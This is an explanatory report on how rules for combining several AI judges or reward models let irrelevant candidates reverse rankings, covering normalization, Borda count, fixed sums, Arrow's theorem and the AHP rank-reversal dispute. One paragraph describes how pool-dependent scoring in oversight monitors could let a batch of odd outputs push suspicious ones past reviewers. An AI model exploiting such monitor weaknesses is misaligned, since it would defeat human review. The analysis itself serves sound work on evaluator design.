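# How the candidate pool changes the winner when combining several AI judges

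## What is being combined, and when a candidate counts as irrelevant

Developers of language models often use automated evaluators, called judges, to assess what the models write. A judge may be a language model with a grading prompt, a reward model (a network that predicts how much people would like an answer) or a programmed check such as a test suite. A developer who uses several judges also needs an aggregation rule, which turns their scores or rankings into one ranking, one winner or one reward. Under many common rules, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the comparison, even when those others have no chance of winning.

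For example, a developer samples four answers to a question, and two judges score each answer from 0 to 10, one for correctness and one for clarity. The judges may use their scales differently, so the developer rescales each judge's scores so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds each answer's two scores.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Total, all four answers | Total, without D |
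|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | – |

Answer A wins. The developer then notices that D is unreadable and deletes it, and now B wins, although neither judge has changed a score. D's zero had stretched the clarity scale, so the two-point gap between A and B covered only a quarter of it. Without D, the gap covers two thirds.

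The candidate pool is the set of answers or models being compared at one time. In this case, removing one hopeless candidate changed the result.

### Where developers combine judges

Sometimes each judge measures a different quality, as above. In other cases all the judges measure the same thing, and the developer hopes that their biases will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the judges' errors overlapped so heavily that a panel was worth only about two or three independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth improved almost nothing. The winner's dependence on the candidate pool is a separate problem, because the winner in the table would still change even if both judges were perfectly accurate about what they measure.

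The simplest use of a panel is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one the aggregation rule ranks first. Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, did something close to this to build a training set for a personal-finance model. At each stage of the pipeline, two language models ranked several candidate texts, and the top-ranked text went on to the next stage. Only first place matters in such a scheme, so a change further down the ranking does not affect the result.

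Training depends on the whole order of the candidates, and often on the distances between their scores, rather than only on which one wins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training step makes high-reward answers more likely. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods merge conflicting human judgments, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that strong optimization can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability. A seemingly minor flaw in the aggregation can therefore grow during training.

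Judges are also used for oversight, where they check a model's outputs for signs of trouble, such as deception or dangerous content, and people review the worst cases. If reviewers have time for fifty outputs a day, the pool is all of that day's outputs. When the combining rule depends on the pool, a batch of strange but harmless outputs could reverse the order of two suspicious ones near the cut-off, so that reviewers read the wrong one. Reviewing every output whose score crosses a fixed threshold would prevent this, provided the scores don't depend on the pool, but the reviewers' workload would then vary from day to day.

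### What a judge reports

A judge can score one answer without seeing the others. Scores and grades contain more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes that the grades "good" and "acceptable" give the same ranking as "good" and "terrible", but do not mean the same thing.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Reward models are usually trained on such comparisons, and according to Halpern and colleagues, developers often split longer rankings into pairs. A judge can also rank a whole list. To evaluate the finished finance model, Theerthala showed each judge all the competing answers to 504 questions, one question at a time, without the models' names. The judges ranked the answers on accuracy, plausibility and relevance. One judge repeated the ranking five times and the other repeated it three times, with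 the answers in a new random order each time.

The format matters because the candidate pool can affect the result in two ways. A judge that sees the whole list may score A higher after reading D. Or the scores may stay the same while the rule alone changes the order, as in the table. Telling these apart requires the stored scores, not just the final winner. If rerunning the rule on those scores with D removed changes the result, the rule must have caused the change.

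### Three families of rule

Within-pool normalization rescales each judge's scores by a statistic of the current pool before adding them. The table uses the min-max version. If s(x) is a judge's score for answer x, the rescaled score is

(s(x) − lowest score in the pool) / (highest score in the pool − lowest score in the pool)

The other common version, the z-score, is

(s(x) − mean score in the pool) / (standard deviation of the scores in the pool)

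where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Applied to the table, z-scores also put A first with D present and B first without it. Developers have a good reason to rescale. A cautious judge that gives every answer between 4 and 6 would otherwise have little say next to one that uses the full range from 0 to 10.

Borda count gives an answer one point each time a judge ranks it above a rival. Textbooks often give every answer one extra point per judge, which doesn't change the order. Theerthala converted the judges' rankings into Borda points and averaged them. Halpern and colleagues define the same quantity as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a random answer from the comparison pool.

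The survey also presents a theorem linking Borda count to the Bradley–Terry method, the standard way to train a reward model. This method fits scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each answer any score, the result ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Real training meets neither condition, so the match is only approximate. Still, developers may be using something close to Borda count without knowing it. The survey is about human annotators, but the proof does not depend on who makes the comparisons.

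A fixed weighted sum adds the judges' scores with weights and scales that the developer sets in advance:

total(x) = w₁·s₁(x) + w₂·s₂(x) + …

With equal weights on the raw scores in the table, A totals 15 and B totals 14, whether or not D is in the pool. The difference between two totals depends only on those two answers' scores, so a third answer cannot change it. A developer can still rescale each judge's scores by dividing them by a standard deviation measured once on a reference set of older answers, provided that number then stays fixed. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how much clarity a point of correctness is worth, and revisit that decision if a judge's scoring drifts.

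### Two conditions with one name

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In this field, the requirement that third candidates should not interfere is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the name covers two different conditions.

The better known condition comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet it together with a few other mild requirements. Arrow's condition applies to a fixed pool. If judges change their minds about other candidates but every judge's view of X against W stays the same, the combined order of X and W must not change.

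Borda count fails this test, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Three judges rank four candidates. One ranks them W, X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them X, W, Y, Z. Each judge gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so X leads W by 8 to 7. The first judge then moves X to the bottom, giving W, Y, Z, X. W now leads by 7 to 6, although no judge has changed the order of W and X.

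The choice condition, also called Chernoff's axiom or Sen's property alpha, applies when the pool changes but the judges' views stay fixed. It requires a candidate that wins in a large pool to also win in any smaller pool that contains it. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* recounts Sen's intuition that a world champion must also be the champion of their own country. In a well-known joke, a diner violates the condition by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

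Borda count also fails here. In the last set of rankings, W leads X by 7 to 6, but X wins the recount by 2 to 1 once Y and Z are deleted.

So far the two conditions seem to travel together, but a small change in procedure separates them. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, distinguish recounting Borda points after a deletion from keeping the original totals. A developer who keeps the totals of 7 and 6 can delete Y and Z, and W stays ahead. No deletion of losers will ever change the winner, so the choice condition holds. Arrow's condition still fails, because W owes its lead to where the first judge placed Y and Z. (Freezing the totals only helps with deletions. A newly sampled answer has no total, and the judges have to rank again.)

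Conversely, a rule can satisfy Arrow's condition and give no protection against a changing pool. One example, though nobody would adopt it, is a rule that follows the correctness judge alone when the pool has an even number of answers and the clarity judge alone when the number is odd. Within any fixed pool, the judges' rankings of other answers don't affect how the rule orders A and B, so Arrow's condition holds. But adding one answer changes which judge the rule follows, and that can reverse the order of A and B.

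The confusion goes back to Arrow's book. To motivate the condition, Arrow described an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, and argued that only the rankings of the surviving candidates should matter. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this example shrinks the pool and leaves the voters' opinions unchanged. Scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether Arrow mixed up the two ideas. Holliday and Pacuit offer a more charitable reading, in which Arrow had in mind a stronger condition that covers both kinds of change. Another of Arrow's examples fits this reading. Three voters rank four candidates, and the Borda winner leads the runner-up by 7 to 5. If a candidate whom every voter ranks below the winner is removed, the two leaders tie.

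With AI judges, a changing pool is the usual problem, because developers are always drawing more samples, filtering out bad ones and removing duplicates. The rest of this report uses "pool independence" for the choice condition extended from the winner to the whole ranking. It means that the order of two candidates does not change when others enter or leave, provided the judges' scores for those two (or their rankings of one against the other) stay the same. A violation, called a reversal, is a change in the order of two candidates caused only by others entering or leaving.

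### Newcomers that win and newcomers that lose

The choice condition allows a new candidate to win. This is not a defect, because best-of-n selection exists to take advantage of the chance that a larger sample contains something better. The condition is violated when the new candidate loses but adding it changes which existing candidate wins.

Holliday and Pacuit give an example with five voters. Three prefer P to Q and two prefer Q to P, so P wins. R is then added, and every voter ranks it directly below Q. Under Borda count, Q gains five points because all five voters rank it above R, while P gains only three. Adding R therefore makes Q the winner with 7 points, ahead of P with 6, although R itself finishes last with 2.

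A new candidate that wins can also reverse the order of the answers below it. In the table, with D gone, B led A by 1.40 to 1.33. Suppose the developer samples an answer E that scores 10 on both counts. E wins, as it should, but it also stretches both scales, and A now leads B by 1.03 to 0.93. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which returns only E, but it matters in training, where A and B also receive rewards and E has changed which of them gets more.

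Some critics object to the word "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports political scientist Gerry Mackie's argument that in the 2000 American presidential election, Abraham Lincoln was irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore, but Ralph Nader was not, because he was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as observable as any others. One can defend within-pool normalization the same way. D's zero is evidence that the clarity judge uses the bottom of its scale, so a two-point gap between A and B may be small by that judge's standards.

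The evidence is real, but it is about the judge, and it remains just as good after D leaves the pool. A developer could collect it from a thousand earlier answers and keep the resulting estimate of the judge's habits. It is much harder to justify an estimate that changes with the four answers the model happened to produce.

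## How each rule lets other candidates in: a worked example

Suppose two judges score five answers from 0 to 10, seeing one answer at a time, and the developer weights the judges equally. The candidate pool starts with only A, B and C, and D and E are added later.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 6.5 |

Both judges place D and E below B, so neither newcomer should win under any reasonable rule. The next table works out the totals of A and B before and after they arrive. The z-scores use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers rather than by one fewer. (Dividing by one fewer would change both judges' figures by the same factor and leave the order alone.)

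| Rule | A, three answers | B, three answers | A, five answers | B, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 9 + 5 = **14** | 6 + 7 = 13 | 9 + 5 = **14** | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Min-max | 3/3 + 3/5 = **1.60** | 0/3 + 5/5 = 1.00 | 9/9 + 3/5 = 1.60 | 6/9 + 5/5 = **1.67** |
| Z-score | 1.67/1.25 + 0.33/2.05 = **1.50** | −1.33/1.25 + 2.33/2.05 = 0.07 | 4.4/3.50 − 0.3/1.78 = 1.09 | 1.4/3.50 + 1.7/1.78 = **1.36** |
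| Borda | 2 + 1 = **3** | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = **6** |

The fixed sum puts A first both times. Under the other three rules, A wins the first time and B wins the second, with D and E finishing behind both.

In the min-max row, B's gain came from judge 1. In the pool of three, B had that judge's lowest score, so it got 0. When D joined with a lower score, B's unchanged 6 became 0.67, while A's total stayed the same.

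### Dividing by the spread

Min-max and z-scores have the same form. For each judge j, the rule subtracts a number cⱼ from the scores (the pool's lowest score or its mean), divides by a spread rⱼ (the range or the standard deviation) and multiplies by the judge's weight wⱼ:

total(x) = sum over judges of wⱼ · (sⱼ(x) − cⱼ) / rⱼ

If we subtract B's total from A's, every cⱼ drops out:

lead of A over B = sum over judges of wⱼ · (sⱼ(A) − sⱼ(B)) / rⱼ

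Centring alone never causes a reversal, because subtracting the pool's mean from a judge's scores moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the gaps between answers unchanged. Dividing by the spread can cause one, because a newcomer may change one judge's spread much more than another's. Under min-max, adding D and E widened judge 1's range from 3 to 9 and left judge 2's at 5, so A's lead fell from 3/3 − 2/5 = 0.60 to 3/9 − 2/5 = −0.07. Under z-scores, it fell from 1.43 to −0.27.

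If every judge prefers A to B, a newcomer can't put B ahead, because every term in the formula's sum stays positive whatever spread it is divided by. A reversal therefore needs at least two judges who disagree about the pair and whose spreads change in different proportions. If a newcomer doubled both judges' ranges, A's lead would halve, but A would still be ahead.

With two judges the exact condition is simple. Say judge 1 prefers A by a points and judge 2 prefers B by b points. A leads when w₁·a/r₁ is larger than w₂·b/r₂, which rearranges to

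a / b > (w₂ · r₁) / (w₁ · r₂)

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, the number of judge 1's points that offset one point from judge 2. The order of A and B reverses when a/b, which is 3/2 = 1.5 in the example, lies between the old and new rates. Adding D and E raised the min-max rate from 3/5 = 0.6 to 9/5 = 1.8 and the z-score rate from 0.61 to 1.97, so judge 2's points became worth about three times as much under both rules, without anyone deciding that they should. Under the fixed sum, the rate stayed at 1.

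Choosing other weights does not solve the problem. If the developer triples judge 2's weight, the min-max exchange rate goes from 1.8 to 5.4, and B wins in both pools. But any pair whose a/b falls between 1.8 and 5.4 becomes vulnerable instead. A big lead is not much protection either. A led by 1.60 to 1.00 before the new answers were added, and one answer with a zero was enough to overturn that lead.

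That answer was D. Under min-max, E has no effect once D is in the pool, because it doesn't extend either judge's range. Every newcomer changes the z-scores, but not always in the same direction. A newcomer raises a judge's standard deviation if its score is a bit more than one standard deviation from that judge's mean, and lowers it if the score is closer. D was 7.3 points below judge 1's mean and only 1.3 points above judge 2's, so it raised judge 1's standard deviation from 1.25 to 3.35 and lowered judge 2's from 2.05 to 1.87. Both changes gave judge 2's points more weight relative to judge 1's.

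The result before D and E were added also depended on a losing candidate, C. Without C, min-max gives A and B one 1 and one 0 each, and the z-scores are 1 and −1 for A and −1 and 1 for B. Both rules produce a tie, as does Borda count. These rules always tie when two equally weighted judges disagree about two candidates, because the pool is their only basis for telling a large gap from a small one. C broke the tie in A's favour because its score of 2 from judge 2 made that judge's preference for B look small. Under these rules, A and B have no ranking independent of the pool that D and E could have distorted.

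### Borda count and the candidates in between

Borda count has no spread to divide by, so the other candidates must come in another way. Suppose a judge ranks A above B with m candidates in between. Every candidate below B is also below A, so those give both answers the same number of points. A gets one further point for beating B, and one for each of the m candidates in between. The judge therefore adds 1 + m to A's lead. A judge who ranks B above A subtracts 1 + m, counting the candidates between them in that judge's ranking. Over all judges:

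lead of A over B = sum over judges of ±(1 + mⱼ), with a plus where the judge prefers A and a minus where the judge prefers B

In the pool of three, judge 1's order is A, C, B. One candidate lies between A and B, so judge 1 contributes +2 to A's lead over B. Judge 2's order is B, A, C, which contributes −1, so A leads by 1. When D and E join the pool, judge 1 puts both at the bottom and still contributes +2. Judge 2's order becomes B, E, D, A, C. Two candidates now lie between B and A, so judge 2 contributes −3 and B leads by 1.

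Judge 2 scored B two points above A both times. Borda count ignores the size of that difference and measures how strongly the judge prefers B by the number of candidates ranked between them. That is a reasonable guess when candidates are spread evenly along the judge's scale, but here two candidates happened to score between A's 5 and B's 7.

Borda count therefore reacts to different newcomers than the normalized sums do. Suppose the pool of five gains a blank answer that gets 0 from both judges. Judge 2's range grows from 5 to 7 while judge 1's stays at 9, so the min-max exchange rate falls to 9/7, or about 1.29. Because that is below 1.5, A wins again, by 1.71 to 1.67. A also wins again under z-scores. B still wins under Borda count, because neither judge places the blank answer between A and B. A developer who filters out blank or broken answers before counting will change some min-max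 winners but no Borda winners, provided the judges rank those answers last.

A mediocre newcomer scoring 7 and 6 would not extend either judge's range, so the other answers' min-max scores would not change. Under Borda count, it would fall between A and B in both judges' rankings. This would increase A's lead with judge 1 and B's lead with judge 2 by the same amount, so the two effects would cancel. D and E had a net effect because only one judge placed them between A and B.

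Near-copies of existing candidates often land in such gaps. In *From Variability to Stability*, Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 recommendation algorithms on 30 datasets, which can be treated as the judges. They then added an imitation of one algorithm, with scores up to 15% better or worse than the original's, and checked whether the ranking changed. Ranking by average position, which gives the same order as Borda count, was unstable. So was Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an algorithm beats on a majority of datasets and subtracts the number that beat it. Averaging the raw scores was stable, as any fixed sum of scores must be, because adding a candidate doesn't change the others' scores.

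### What the fixed sum requires, and what it costs

The fixed sum has the same lead formula as the normalized sums, with constants in place of the spreads. D and E cannot affect the lead as long as the judges score each answer alone and the developer doesn't change the weights or scales. In practice, either condition can fail, and the pool can then affect the lead again.

One way other candidates can affect the result is through the weights. A developer may fit them to past data, for example by finding the weights that best reproduce people's choices among earlier answers. Those weights partly reflect which answers people had to choose from. Adding D to today's comparison still can't change the order of A and B, but the order may change if the developer refits the weights next week with today's answers in the data.

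Refreshing the scales has a similar effect. Suppose the developer divides each judge's scores by the range seen in the latest batch, to keep up with drift. If yesterday's batch was A, B and C, the divisors are 3 and 5, and A beats B today whatever else is in the pool. If yesterday's batch also included D and E, the divisors are 9 and 5, and B wins. This is within-pool normalization with a day's delay. A running average over many batches shrinks the effect because one odd answer counts for little, but a lasting change in the kind of answers the model writes still changes the exchange rate between the judges' scores.

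Finally, if the judges see the whole list, a fixed sum passes any change in their scores straight through to the totals.

Even when the developer avoids all this, a fixed sum gives the most influence to the judge with the widest scale. Suppose judge 2 scores out of 100 instead of 10, with its scores scaled up to match. A now has 9 + 50 = 59 and B has 6 + 70 = 76, so B wins. If judge 1 is the one scoring out of 100, A wins by 95 to 67, and judge 2 could not change that even by giving A a 0 and B a 10. Whether A or B wins under a fixed sum never depended on D, but it did depend on treating one point from each judge as equal. In the original example, this happened by default because both judges scored out of 10.

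Even when judges use the same printed scale, a cautious judge whose scores vary little has little influence on the average. Normalizing the scores corrects for this. In Shevchenko and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the top algorithm's typical score on a standard measure of ranking quality ranged from about 0.014 on one group of datasets to 0.124 on another. A 10% improvement on the second group therefore moves a plain average about nine times as much as a 10% improvement on the first. One algorithm, LightGCL, came second by plain average and sixth by average position.

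The same study also tested how much the result depends on the choice of datasets. It ranked the algorithms on pairs of random sets of five datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.717 with plain averages and 0.825 with average positions. Although adding algorithms didn't affect the plain average, the choice of datasets affected it more than it affected average positions, probably because a few datasets with large numbers can decide the outcome. For a panel of judges, this would mean that a plain sum of scores is safer than average positions when the candidates change, but riskier when the judges change.

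### The same dispute in decision analysis

Researchers who study choices involving several criteria argued over this problem forty years ago, in a dispute about the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. For each criterion, such as price or comfort, the decision maker compares the options in pairs and rates one as, for instance, three times as good as another. The method turns these ratios into shares that add up to 1, multiplies the shares by the criterion's weight, and adds the results for each option. The criteria correspond to judges, and making the shares add up to 1 is a kind of within-pool normalization that divides by the pool's total instead of its range or standard deviation.

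Belton and Gear (1983) published the first example of a reversal in Saaty's method in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Peng, Liu, Wu and Yang (2025) reproduce the numbers. The example has three equally weighted criteria, and the newcomer is an exact copy of B, the leading option.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result, three options | Result, with the copy |
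|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | **0.37** |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | **0.47** | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

The lead formula explains the result if we replace each criterion's spread with its total. Adding the copy of B raised the total for criterion 1, where B is strong, from 11 to 20, but raised the total for criterion 2, where A is strong, only from 11 to 12. Each point on criterion 1 lost nearly half its value while each point on criterion 2 lost almost none, so the copy hurt B. Under Borda count, by contrast, adding slightly worse copies ranked just below B helps B.

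Peng and colleagues recount that Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas defended the method by objecting that nobody would list the same option twice. They also report that the decision theorist James Dyer answered with a near-copy, scoring 8, 1 and 8. With the near-copy added, A still overtakes B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, used a third option that resembled neither of the others. On two equally weighted criteria, A has 1 and 3 and B has 3 and 1, so they tie. The third option has 2 and 1, so it is no better than B on either criterion. Adding it changes the criterion totals from 4 and 4 to 6 and 5, and A moves ahead of B by 23/60 to 21/60.

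Peng and colleagues raise a different objection. The decision maker in this method may use only whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, so B's advantage of 9/8 over A on criterion 3 is not allowed. If it is rounded to 1, A and B are tied before the copy is added and A leads afterwards. Peng and colleagues do not count this as a reversal, but adding the copy still breaks the tie. With another rounding they try, the full reversal still occurs.

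#### Saaty's defence

Saaty's main answer was that a new option sometimes ought to change the order of the old ones. *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* borrows the example of a woman choosing between two hats. She leans towards hat A until the shop assistant finds another just like it, then buys hat B to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. With Saaty's weights of 0.4 on style and 0.6 on rareness, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40 before the duplicate appears, and B wins by 0.51 to 0.24 afterwards.

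The woman's choice makes sense, but the calculation does not justify the normalization. The two hats tie on rareness before the discovery, and afterwards Saaty enters B as six times as rare as A. The judgment about A and B has changed, and a fixed weighted sum could also reflect that change. Schoner argues more generally that if scarcity matters, it should be one of the criteria, so that the decision maker can assess it directly.

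In another of Saaty's examples, the judgments stay the same. A company prefers Jack to Susan because Jack has computer skills that nobody else there has, although Susan is better at everything else. It then hires John, who has the same skills but is not as good as Jack. Now the company values Susan more than Jack. This is persuasive only because the company employs all three people at once. A developer choosing twenty answers for a training set is in a similar position, since a second copy of an answer adds little to the set. Best-of-n selection keeps only one answer, so a discarded answer that resembles the winner does not make the winner less useful.

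Schoner gives an example of what goes wrong when the options do not coexist in this way. Someone choosing a summer sport rates tennis above golf. They then hear about hiking and give it the same ratings as tennis. The method may now recommend golf, even though they would choose either tennis or hiking over golf if those were the only two options.

Schoner also offers a test for telling the two kinds of case apart, using a story from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak, fearing the cook will ruin the salmon. The waiter mentions that frogs' legs are available, and the diner concludes that the cook must be good and switches to salmon. If the waiter then says the frogs' legs have run out, the diner still wants salmon, because what they learned about the cook is still true. A justified change of order therefore remains when the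 option that prompted it is removed. In the A-to-E example, deleting D and E puts A back in first place under all three pool-dependent rules, so by Schoner's test those reversals were not justified.

#### Dyer's reply

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called the method's rankings "arbitrary" and blamed the assumption that one can weight the criteria without looking at the options. He proposed combining the method with multiattribute utility theory, which gives each criterion its own scale before weighing one against another. Saaty replied in the same issue of *Management Science*.

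Schoner's example of a house purchase illustrates Dyer's complaint. One house has a location worth 20 and a size worth 5, in some common unit, while another has a location worth 4 and a size worth 10. Location is four times as important as size judging by the first house, but size is two and a half times as important as location judging by the second. Which matters more depends on the amounts of location and size being compared. The same is true of equal weights for two AI judges. Schoner concludes that importance weights are conversion factors between units, and that a weight chosen for one set of units is wrong for another. Normalizing over the pool changes the units whenever the pool changes, but leaves the weights the same.

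Schoner's own repair uses a "linking pin". The decision maker picks one house and gives it a score of 1 on every criterion, so that the other houses' scores become multiples of its scores. They then say how much that house's location is worth compared with its size. This sets an exchange rate between location and size that doesn't change when a third house is added. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, a 2004 paper, likewise proposes tying the weights to the normalization.

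More recently, Peng and colleagues claimed that a revised method Belton and Gear published in 1985 still produces reversals. The revised method gives the best option on each criterion a score of 1, and adjusts the weights whenever a new best appears, so that existing options keep their relative values. Peng and colleagues apply it to three options with equal starting weights. If A enters first, B ends up ahead by 67 to 63. If B enters first, A ends up ahead by 28 to 18. But within each run, the ratio of A to B does not change when the third option arrives. A and B rank differently in the two runs because the equal starting weights made A's three scores equally valuable in the first run and B's three scores equally valuable in the second. The difference is therefore not a reversal but the result of using two different exchange rates between the criteria, and no rule can settle which rate is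 right.

Another option is to multiply an answer's scores instead of adding them, which gives A 9 × 5 = 45 and B 6 × 7 = 42. Dividing all of a judge's scores by the pool's total divides both products by the same number, so their order stays the same. *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules* (1994) shows that multiplicative rules avoid the Belton–Gear reversal. They also remove the trouble with wide scales, since a judge scoring out of 100 instead of 10 multiplies every product by ten. But they depend heavily on where a scale has its zero. Subtracting the pool's mean or minimum doesn't change the order of sums but can reverse the order of two products, and a single 0 from one judge makes the product 0 whatever the other judges gave. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reject multiplication because it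 gives the wrong answer when the criteria are measurable quantities that add up.

By then Saaty's side had accepted that users often want a stable order. To provide one, Saaty and colleagues recommend an "ideal mode", which divides each criterion's scores by the best score instead of the total. They say that all the well-known software for the method includes it. They keep the original version for cases where being unique is part of an option's value, and report that the two versions usually agree unless the pool contains copies or near-copies.

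*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) reviews the causes of rank reversals across many decision methods and names normalization over the full set of options as a main cause. It lists the ideal mode, which divides by each judge's best score, among the remedies that do not depend on the set. But this independence holds only while the best scores stay the same. Adding D and E leaves them unchanged, so A wins by 1.71 to 1.67 in both pools. Reward models, however, often have no upper limit on their scores. If judge 1 is such a model, it might give a new answer 12 while judge 2 gives it 0. The new answer would finish last of the three with a total of 1.00, but A would fall to 1.46 and B would win with 1.50.

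Saaty and colleagues have a procedure that avoids this problem. The user keeps the best scores from the first set of options as the standard, so later options can score above 1. The new answer would then get 12/9, or 1.33, and A and B would keep their totals of 1.71 and 1.67. Because the scales no longer change, the method becomes a fixed weighted sum.

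## What the theorems rule out and what they allow

Borda count and within-pool normalization both let losing candidates change the winner. A developer might hope that a cleverer way of combining the judges' rankings would avoid this. Arrow's theorem, which dates from 1950, shows that any such method must have some other serious fault. If there are at least two judges and three candidates, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all five of these conditions:

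- The rule accepts any combination of rankings that the judges might produce.
- It returns one consistent ranking, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If every judge ranks A above B, so does the rule.
- The rule's order of A and B depends only on how each judge orders A and B.
- No single judge dictates the result whatever the other judges think.

The fourth condition is Arrow's independence condition, which applies to a fixed pool. A ranking rule with pool independence has to satisfy it too. Such a rule must order A and B in the full pool just as it would if they were the only two candidates, and with only two candidates it has nothing to go on except each judge's order of A and B. The theorem therefore also rules out pool independence for any ranking rule that meets the other four conditions. (Freezing the original Borda totals gets round this only because the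 frozen totals still contain the judges' views of the deleted candidates.)

### Why there is no perfect ranking rule

A group of judges is decisive if the rule ranks one candidate above another whenever everyone in the group does, however the other judges rank them. The full panel is decisive by the third condition. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more judges contains a smaller decisive group. Applying this result repeatedly leaves a single decisive judge, who is a dictator.

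To find the smaller group, split a decisive group into two parts and suppose the judges rank three candidates like this:

| Judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 of the group | A | B | C |
| Part 2 of the group | C | A | B |
| Everyone else | B | C | A |

Both parts rank A above B, so the rule must too. It must then either rank A above C, or rank C at least level with A and therefore above B. In the first case, part 1 has prevailed against all the other judges, because only part 1 ranks A above C. In the second case, part 2 has prevailed, because only part 2 ranks C above B.

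If a group of judges prevails against all the others on one pair of candidates, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose part 1 prevailed on A over C. Now let every judge in part 1 rank the candidates A, C, B, while all the other judges put C first and order A and B however they like. The rule puts A above C, as before, and C above B, because the judges are unanimous about that. It must then put A above B, even if every judge outside part 1 disagrees. By the fourth condition, C's position can't have affected this result, so the rule puts A above B whenever every judge in part 1 does. The same argument, with other candidates in these roles, shows that part 1 is decisive on every pair.

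With one judge per row of the table, two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to every ranking rule, but it shows only that each rule fails for some set of rankings. How often a rule fails depends on the judges and the candidates.

### Scores on a common scale

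A fixed weighted sum returns a consistent ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator and satisfies pool independence. The theorem doesn't rule it out because it uses the judges' scores, not just their rankings. In the A-to-E example, the fixed sum put A ahead of B by 14 to 13. If judge 1 had given A 7.5 instead of 9, neither judge's ranking would have changed, but B would have won by 13 to 12.5.

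Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that the impossibility still holds when judges report how strong their preferences are, if each judge's zero and unit are arbitrary. A rule must then give the same result if one judge's scores double, but adding the scores with fixed weights can give a different one.

In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules are possible depending on how scores can be compared between judges. They kept unanimity and the independence condition that the order of A and B depends only on their scores, and they required equal treatment of the judges. If a one-point gap means the same from every judge, though their zeros may differ, the only rule that meets these conditions ranks candidates by the plain sum of their scores.

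The argument for two judges compares A, which scores 9 and 5, with an imaginary answer that scores 6 and 8. Each judge's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 6 from all of judge 1's scores and 5 from all of judge 2's. That leaves A with 3 and 0 and the imaginary answer with 0 and 3. These are the same scores with the judges swapped, so a rule that treats the judges equally must declare a tie. B scores 6 and 7, which equals the imaginary answer's score from judge 1 and is lower than its score from judge 2. A therefore beats B, as their totals of 14 and 13 imply.

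Levels may instead be comparable while gaps are not. A 6 from one judge is then better than a 5 from another, but nobody can tell by how much. The conditions then lead to a rule called leximin, which ranks answers by their worst score and breaks ties by the next worst. (Excluding a rule that ranks answers by their best score takes one more mild condition, which the sum also meets.) Like the sum, leximin picks B over A whatever C, D and E score, because B's worst score is 6 and A's is 5.

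This way out requires somebody to justify the comparison between judges. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, illustrates the difficulty with an example about drinks. Alice's choices can show how strongly she prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, and Bob's can do the same for beer and vodka. But these facts alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

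AI judges have the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gap between two answers' scores means about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. The gap measures how widely people agree, and they may agree just as widely about a clumsy sentence as about a dangerous instruction. Two reward models, one for style and one for safety, could therefore produce the same gap even when one difference matters much more than the other. For a prompted language model, the meaning of a 7 out of 10 depends on the wording of the prompt.

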